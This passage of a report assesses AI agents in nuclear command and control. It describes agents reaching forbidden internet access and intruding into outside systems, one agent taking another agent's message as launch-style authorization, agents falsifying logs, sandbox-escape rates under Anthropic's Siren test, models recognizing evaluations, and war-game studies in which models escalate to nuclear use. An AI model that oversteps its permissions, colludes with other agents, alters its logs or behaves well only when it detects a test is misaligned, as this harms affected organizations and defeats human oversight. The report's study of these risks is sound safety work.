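This is awkward for nuclear command because positive control depends on persistence. If an attack destroyed every approved route for an order, staff would want an agent to keep looking for another route. The agent would then be in much the same position as the ones at OpenAI, with an urgent task and no permitted way to complete it.

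#### Permission from another agent

One agent recognized in its written reasoning that the next step was unauthorized, so it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, describing the message in its reasoning as a "GO authorization", although the sender had no authority to give one. The two-person rule relies on a second person to catch mistakes, but here the second agent led the first to drop a valid concern.

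Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model can therefore react differently to the same situation, so there is some chance that one will catch another's mistake. But the agents that refused could not stop the hundreds that went ahead.

The 1,200 agents on the message board were still a small minority, between 1% and 6% of those launched if "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000. That percentage is not the chance that any one agent will misbehave, because the agents influenced one another. Tests of single agents do not measure how misconduct spreads in this way. One agent set up the main message board, more than 50 were using it within a few hours, and hundreds with different tasks ended up in the same attack.

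#### Detection and response

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were. Staff rebuilt the shared service, which incidentally erased the message board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on July 19, about a week after the main intrusion into Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers intended, as much as a failure of security.

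OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training of its newest models, kept its largest planned run on hold and began isolating its test environments more strictly. It now also requires automatic monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

The agents had worked without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that much of the danger was avoidable, although OpenAI produced them after it knew what to look for.

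Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the agents unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Thirty minutes may be quick enough for a research laboratory, but a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about that time. Pausing is also safe only if nobody urgently needs the agents' work, and in a command network it might delay a valid order.

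#### How good the evidence is

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using AI models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

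Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the investigators to cover only July 7 to July 13. METR gives the formal starting date as June 26 but says almost everything it reviewed was from July 7 or later. Either way, the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, and most of the public account of them comes from OpenAI.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing at some point. The falsifications METR saw were all small, but they matter for any organization that plans to supervise agents by reading their logs, because a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

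### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each case the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. This was the reverse of the November 1979 false alarm, when people saw a test scenario on a live display. Nuclear forces also hold exercises, and an agent used in both exercises and real operations would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

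Better information might not have prevented the harm. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of causing real damage. But Anthropic also found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they did. It thinks such behavior is unlikely unless someone has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

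Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because an automatic scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts, and many of these may have given the model no opportunity to do harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Mythos 5, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

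### Rates in weakened test environments

Anthropic tests how often an agent will cross a boundary when it has the chance, which these accidents do not show. It gives models tasks inside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the November release of Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, which used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

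Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's test in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox and places something useful for the task just outside it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, all inside a stronger sandbox that protects real systems. A task may stress urgency, but it never tells or permits the model to leave the sandbox.

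Siren measures reaching outside separately from using what is there without a reasonable basis for thinking that use is allowed. The second measure is stricter than the one Pogorelec reports, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Used outside resources without reasonable authorization (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
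| Mythos 5.1 | No figure | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% (range for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2) |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Same range |

Both measures fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce the behavior, although Anthropic is not sure which training changes were responsible. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, so most of the improvement is in what they did next.

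Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission. After Anthropic added a way to report security flaws and an automatic check on each action, the rate of unauthorized use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

#### Why these are not field rates

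Siren measures what a model does after it encounters a tempting flaw. The rate of violations in real use also depends on how often such flaws appear, and nobody knows that for a military network. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and exploits 3.1% of the flaws it encounters. If one task in 10,000 presents a flaw, the agent would cross a boundary about once a year. If one in 100 does, the agent would cross a boundary about every three days. An intruder might also create flaws on purpose, and then past frequency would be a poor guide.

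Siren also ran the models without the protections in Anthropic's commercial products, so ordinary customers should see lower rates. The closest thing to a field measurement is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, which found one class of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one long task. The figure also excludes any such actions that the monitoring missed.

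### Why an agent is hard to certify

Certifying fixed software relies on the program doing the same thing each time under the same conditions, which an agent may not do. In the British exercise, the same model stayed within bounds in 34 runs and exceeded them in nine. One successful test therefore shows little, and testers have to estimate how often an agent exceeds its bounds.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many tests. Just as 300 clean tasks could not rule out a straying rate of 1 in 100 for the Army's agents, 1,700 clean scenarios could not rule out a rate of about 1 in 570. Supporting a limit of one in a million, the Defense Department's standard for premature detonation in an accident, would take about three million trials without a failure. Weapons engineers can supplement trials with an analysis of how each component will behave in a fire or a crash, but no equally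 reliable analysis exists for a large AI model.

Even three million trials would cover only the version and the kinds of situation tested. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. An update can also improve one kind of conduct and worsen another. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on Siren, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A command could keep one version for years to preserve its certification, but it would also keep any flaws that later versions fixed.

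The software around the model also matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI's 100-fold difference also came from what surrounded the model. Certifying a model alone would therefore be of little use, and changing an agent's instructions or tools could invalidate earlier tests.

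#### Models that recognize tests

Some models can tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Models can also work through some problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to examine.

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would pass certification and then misbehave in real use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they detected the evaluation. The improvement should largely carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if it depended on detecting the evaluation.

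A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it is faking good behavior. Suspicion can also make conduct worse, as when Claude mistook real systems for a simulation. Testers can try to make scenarios more realistic. In earlier tests by UK AISI, models could not reliably distinguish copied real tasks from the originals, but they still recognized some of the scenarios meant to test safety. None of the three Anthropic models sabotaged the research it was helping with, but UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might do so only when it was confident of success. Anthropic similarly treats a revealing transcript as a reason to investigate whether the same thing could happen in real use.

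### Narrow permissions

The equipment around an agent can limit what it does even if the model is unreliable. An agent that can only read sensor data cannot transmit an order, whatever text it encounters. Someone could still mislead the people who rely on its summary, but those people would have a chance to notice. Engineers can test such permissions much as they test other equipment, because the permissions do not depend on predicting the model's behavior.

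Tests of AI agents in nuclear command have to cover what the equipment allows in practice. OpenAI's agents had only the permissions they needed to install software, but they used them to set up a message board on a service that was not designed to keep its users apart. Claude's four intrusions began with a connection that the operators did not know was open. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

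Narrow permissions also weaken positive control. An agent allowed to use only three routes for a message cannot try a fourth if all three fail. It could ask a person for wider permission, but that would require a working link to that person and use up some of the minutes the agent was supposed to save.

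## Experiments: AI models in simulated crises and people who rely on AI advice

An agent that can only give advice can still recommend a nuclear launch. Its influence depends on what it recommends and how readily people accept it. Researchers have mostly studied these two factors separately, by putting AI models in charge of imaginary countries and by measuring how people respond to advice from a machine. Researchers have also tested whether a government could gain from deliberately taking people out of a launch decision.

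### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented nations. The models could make trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones.

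The same paper describes tests of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by carrying out simulated nuclear strikes. This disobedience is more directly relevant to negative control than a high rate of escalation is, because a model that escalates with permission has not exceeded its orders.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and both sides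 moved at the same time.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only once because a model had chosen it.

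The 95% figure (20 of 21 games) covers every game in which either side chose an option at or above the level Payne labels tactical use, but two of the higher options are only threats. Payne reports just three cases of a model making a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at least 17 of the 21 games (81%) probably included a simulated strike.

Counting by game also gives a much higher figure than counting by decision. The models made about 650 choices, or roughly 31 per game. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching the tactical level, 96% of games would include at least one such choice. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted these choices as at most 11% of the total for even the most aggressive model. The rate per game still matters because one strike could start a nuclear war, but it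 is a poor measure of how readily a model would recommend a strike on any given occasion.

### How the design of a game affects escalation

#### Scoring and accidents

Payne's scoring favored escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The models did not see the numbers attached to the options, but they saw the outcome of every turn. The absence of concessions is therefore less surprising than it would be in a game that rewarded a settlement.

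The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The LessWrong critique counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games, and two of the three all-out wars resulted from them. Payne acknowledges this, but elsewhere treats those two games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate to all-out war. The simulated accidents could only make an action more severe, but accidents in real command systems can also cause an order to be lost or delayed. A more balanced simulation would include both kinds.

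#### Wording and deadlines

Some scenarios strongly encouraged a nuclear attack. One stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that follows instructions closely might launch because of this wording alone.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one. Payne suggests that training had made it strongly reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one about striking first, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

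The choice of model mattered too. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration, although one copy was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns.

#### Goals and free choice of moves

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests escalation comes from the goals a game gives its AI players. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Their AI players could write their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and again avoided it after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear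 weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs had no menu of moves, so they can't tell how much of the contrast came from the goals and how much from the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the two effects.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. Published work on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders decide.

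These explanations are compatible. Training could give models many arguments for escalation, and an instruction to win could lead them to use those arguments. Familiar history can also push a model toward restraint. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 runs of a game based on the Cuban missile crisis, in which 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. The game allowed at most four moves, and the model may have reproduced the way the real crisis ended. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened.

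### Models as advisers

Two studies from August 2026 asked models for recommendations, which is closer to the role militaries describe. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

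The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random among the five options would give 40%. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the rate for three models.

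The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. A leader who asked once could not tell whether the model would give the same advice if asked again.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenseless rival. Touchent told the models that the leaders expected to win and that launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Five models recommended a launch in most runs under every condition, and four of those did so at least 83% of the time.

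Language made a large difference for some of the others. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the same English prompt, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Each condition had only 30 runs, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

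GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Role of the model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Games in which GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | Games in which GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level | 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | Adviser to a country expected to win, with no risk of retaliation | Recommendations to launch | 93–100% |
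| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing among five options | Recommendations of nuclear threat or use | Between 8% and 23%, the range for all eight models |

The rows use different measures, so they cannot be placed on a single scale. But they show that no single figure describes how often a given model uses nuclear weapons.

#### Comparisons with people

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or state a team's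 actions directly.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds but diverged later. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning that Payne recorded. The difference from Payne's results may come from the scenarios or the models.

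People also use nuclear weapons in war games. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites games by Schneider and colleagues (2023) with military officers, government officials and academics. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. Players know that nobody will die, and a game gives them a reason to act. Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules.

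#### Why a simulated leader is not an adviser in a real command

In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect as soon as the turn ended. In a real command, a president could hear other advice, staff could look for confirmation from other sensors, and crews would check the order before acting. The models also had to choose from the menu every turn, whereas a human adviser can ask for more information or recommend waiting.

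Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he added that models already shape the discussions of human strategists. His results are most useful as a warning about testing. A nuclear warning always comes with a deadline, but a command that tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without one would have concluded that the model was very restrained.

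### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. People may act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm has sounded (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

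Either tendency can cause a mistaken launch or a failure to respond to an attack.

| What the machine reports | If people accept it | If people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that is happening | Leaders receive a correct warning | Leaders may respond too late |
| An attack that is not happening | Leaders may order a mistaken launch | The alarm ends, as it did with Petrov in 1983 |
| No attack, correctly | The forces stay as they are | Staff may act against a threat that does not exist |
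| No attack, although one is happening | Leaders may get no warning | Staff may discover the attack by other means |

Military accidents illustrate the dangers of trusting automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators worked in an organization that relied on the automated settings by default. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

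#### The public and military cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Switching to follow an algorithm's wrong advice is a sign of automation bias, and rejecting its good advice is a sign of algorithm aversion.

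People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. If military staff follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI might make some of them less careful. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also influenced people's answers.

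The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they have no obvious reason to respond differently from the public. This argument is reasonable for the task they tested, but it applies much less to a general or a president.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but their comparison cannot establish this. Only 45% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The cadets also answered in May 2025, about two years after the public survey, and many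 people had become much more familiar with AI by then.

#### Accurate machines are harder to doubt

A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate tool could therefore leave more errors uncaught. Suppose, using invented figures, that one tool errs in 1% of cases and its users catch 90% of the errors. They miss one error per 1,000 cases. If a more accurate tool errs in 0.2% of cases but its users catch 30% of the errors, they miss 1.4 per 1,000. Users would still miss fewer errors with a sufficiently accurate tool, but the example shows why testing a tool without its users is not enough. Nuclear warning is close to the worst case for this problem, because an officer might work with a tool for years without seeing it make a serious mistake.

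### Automated nuclear threats

Automation bias weakens human control by accident, but a government might also weaken it on purpose. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the country that made it. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such disputes to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly force the other side to back down.

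Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Participants read an ambiguous warning from President Vladimir Putin to NATO, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

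| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable than the one under human control? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.56 points) | Yes, slightly |

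The 2023 wording included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might let someone override the computer.

The politicians are the most relevant group. They put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation made the politicians less certain of their estimates, or that it would give them a better excuse for backing down. Neither explanation has been tested. The result also needs repeating, because 9 points in a group of 117 is only about ten people.

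#### Why a government might accept less control

The danger in these results is that the threat works because human control is weaker. A leader who kept a reliable way to stop the launch would make the threat less convincing. To gain the full advantage, a government would have to give up its ability to correct a mistake and convince its rival that it had done so. A false detection of a NATO missile could then set off a nuclear strike with no officer able to question the detection.

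Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automatic response system based on AI, because new weapons could destroy its command before anyone ordered retaliation. Their concern was positive control, and fear of decapitation also led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

#### Objections

A rival has to believe that the automatic system is switched on. In the experiments, participants learned that British and US intelligence agencies had confirmed this. Real governments might be less sure. More than 30 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, historians still disagree about whether it ever installed an automatic trigger. A government could also bluff by announcing such a system and secretly keeping an override. If its rivals expected a bluff, the government would have harmed itself politically for little gain.

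Such threats could have considerable drawbacks. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit nuclear threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these effects, but in the 2023 experiment it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. This perception could help the country making the threat by frightening its opponent, but its own leaders would also face the risk of an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings are no reason for a state to adopt such a system.

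A survey about an imaginary invasion also can't reproduce a crisis in which a government has allies to defend and intelligence to weigh. All three experiments used one scenario and one target country. They provide modest evidence that a leader might be tempted to automate a threat, and weaker evidence that such a threat would succeed.

### Common ground and untested combinations

In all three kinds of experiment, a change in description could alter the response. Adding a few sentences made some models recommend nuclear options more often, labeling an adviser as competent made people more willing to follow it, and describing a computer as in charge made a Russian threat more frightening to the public. The people who write an agent's instructions or design the screen that presents its advice could therefore influence a nuclear decision without changing the data.

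No published experiment has combined these effects by giving people in a simulated nuclear command an AI agent with tools and network access. Multiplying the separate results would be a mistake, because a short deadline might affect both the model and the people. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of crises and that people follow such advice 20% of the time, for a product of 2%. If a short deadline raised these rates to 50% and 60%, people would follow a recommendation to threaten nuclear use in 30% of crises with short deadlines, 15 times the original figure.

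The experiments also leave out most of what warning officers experience. A 12-minute survey cannot reproduce years of shifts in which the machine is almost always right and no attack ever comes. No published study has measured how serving officers or national leaders would treat an agent's advice under those conditions.

Reliable use has received the least attention. Researchers have counted how often models escalate, but not how often they fail to pass on a valid order. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A researcher can avoid a refusal by rewording the question, but in a command network the same refusal could stop an unlawful order or block a valid one. Nobody has tested whether a model could tell the two kinds of order apart.

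## Expert analysis: what agents would change in warning, decision and communication

No published experiment has put an agent into a simulated nuclear command, so views about its effects rest on experts' reasoning. Most experts consider one function at a time, because software that schedules repairs raises different problems from software that advises a president. Austin Long rated the functions in his 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists. A workshop of 30 specialists had done much the same a year earlier, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

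| Function | Long's rating of the risk | The 2025 workshop's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Modest compared with today's semi-automated system | Low for rule-based software, higher for generative AI |
| Planning | Toward the less risky end | Higher risk |
| Advice to leaders | Rises with each step toward recommending actions | Higher risk |
| Transmission of orders | Lower for keeping links open, high for changing an attack | Useful for checking identities and signals, riskier with generative AI |
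| Maintenance | Modest or negligible | Little risk |

Generative AI means models that produce new text, images or sound. None of these ratings is based on a numerical estimate, and most concern AI in general. An agent that can act on a network would often warrant a higher rating than a program that only analyzes data for the same function.

### Function by function

#### Warning

Experts expect AI to improve positive control by helping staff recognize a real attack earlier. Agahi thinks AI could improve how staff process, verify and view warning data. Long suggests combining sensor readings with records of past missile launches and with intelligence about a rival's readiness and submarine patrols.

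The main danger is a false alarm, which could lead a president to give a valid order by mistake. Long expects AI to compare well with the present system on false alarms but gives no error rate for either.

Adding readiness data could also reverse the gain. The calculation for false warnings showed that the same alarm can mean a 1% chance of attack on an ordinary day and a 91% chance in a severe crisis. A program that mistook a military exercise for preparations for war would push staff toward the 91% figure before any sensor had reported a launch. The opposite error would weaken positive control, because a program that had learned to dismiss alarms might dismiss a real one.

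*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) opposes any use of language-model agents to combine intelligence data for lethal operations. It argues that the agent takes over both the initiative and the interpretation, so a person who approves the result no longer exercises real judgment. The paper is about battlefields, but the objection would be at least as strong in nuclear warning, where staff have only minutes to form their own view of the data.

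#### Planning and advice

If no prepared plan fits a crisis, AI could help staff write workable options sooner. Long compares this with the software that already helps plan bomber routes. The workshop's participants were more worried, because planning depends on judgments about a rival's forces and likely threats, and they feared that a model would learn those judgments from theory or biased information.

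The disagreement over planning shrinks if plans made with ample time are considered separately from those made quickly. Participants were less concerned about results that people could check without time pressure, which would include most peacetime plans but few options written in a crisis.

An agent that only drafts options cannot launch anything, but its choice of options narrows what leaders consider, as Agent Network's does for conventional commanders. The agent could also weaken positive control instead of strengthening it. A longer list of options takes longer to read, and workshop participants warned that people who rely on machines may lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

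#### Leadership conferencing

US presidents have a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages. A tablet could show the same pages, then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later versions could predict what information the president was looking for and finally recommend courses of action. He thinks each stage could be reasonable but would be riskier than the last. The president could end up with an AI adviser this way without anyone having made a single decision to provide one.

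Faster answers would help positive control by leaving more of the conference for discussion, but the way they are presented could influence the decision. In a paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Federation of American Scientists, contrasted a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both could describe the same image. Wolfsthal added that Congress often confirms or promotes the officials who advise a president, which gives them a democratic standing that software lacks.

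AI could also help verify who is on the line. Shanahan warns that an adversary might forge audio or video of a political or military leader, and a conference that accepted a forgery could act on false information. But too strict a check might shut out the real president on a damaged connection.

#### Transmission of orders

An attack could cut many of the links that carry launch orders. Long thinks AI could help restore paths for messages. He notes that engineers developed early packet switching for similar conditions. It splits a message into blocks that can travel by different routes. Restoring paths would strengthen positive control, and it would also strengthen negative control if the message was an order to stop.

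The danger depends on whether the agent only moves messages or can also write them. An agent that forwards a sealed, authenticated order could delay or lose it but should be unable to forge one. An agent that can compose orders is a new possible source of false ones. Even a routing agent could cancel its benefit by mistakenly moving traffic off a working link.

Long also considers software that would adjust an attack in progress. If a missile failed at launch, the software could look for another to cover the same target and check whether the change left a different target uncovered. He thinks this might allow a country to keep fewer weapons. But he places letting software redesign an attack among the riskier uses, even if the software needed the same presidential authentication as a human operator. The forces might carry out different strikes from the ones the president approved.

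#### Maintenance

Experts agree most about maintenance. Using AI to predict faults would keep more of the force ready, which helps positive control. Long thinks AI might also prevent errors like those of 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country. That would help negative control, since staff can't guard a weapon properly if they don't know where it is.

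In its 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists warned against function creep, in which software adopted for support tasks gradually takes on more sensitive work without a new review. For example, a program that reports which missiles are in working order might begin to recommend which ones to assign to a plan. Using one program to monitor every missile could also do more harm than good, because a single error might lead staff to take many working missiles out of service or to miss a fault they all shared.

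### Shanahan's four concerns

The first of four connected concerns that Shanahan raises is that rating functions separately can miss errors that pass from one to another. If ten models work in sequence, each is right 99% of the time, and every error carries through to the end, the final result will be right only about 90% of the time. If people caught 80% of the errors at each stage, it would be right about 98% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on people continuing to check, and Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst under the stress of a crisis. He adds that models working together may behave in ways nobody programmed or predicted.

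He worries that adjacent intelligence and conventional networks could pass such errors to nuclear decision-makers who do not know AI was involved. In September 2025 he judged language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so brittleness may be less of a problem. His point about scarce evidence still applies. Governments have used nuclear weapons in war twice and have seriously considered it in few other crises, so models have very little real experience to learn from.

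Shanahan thinks AI agents pose "enormous risks to nuclear operations" because they can take initiative without direct human involvement and may change as they learn. But he also warns in a note that dismissing a machine's contribution in favor of instinct could be equally calamitous.

#### Are prohibitions harder to enforce than tasks?
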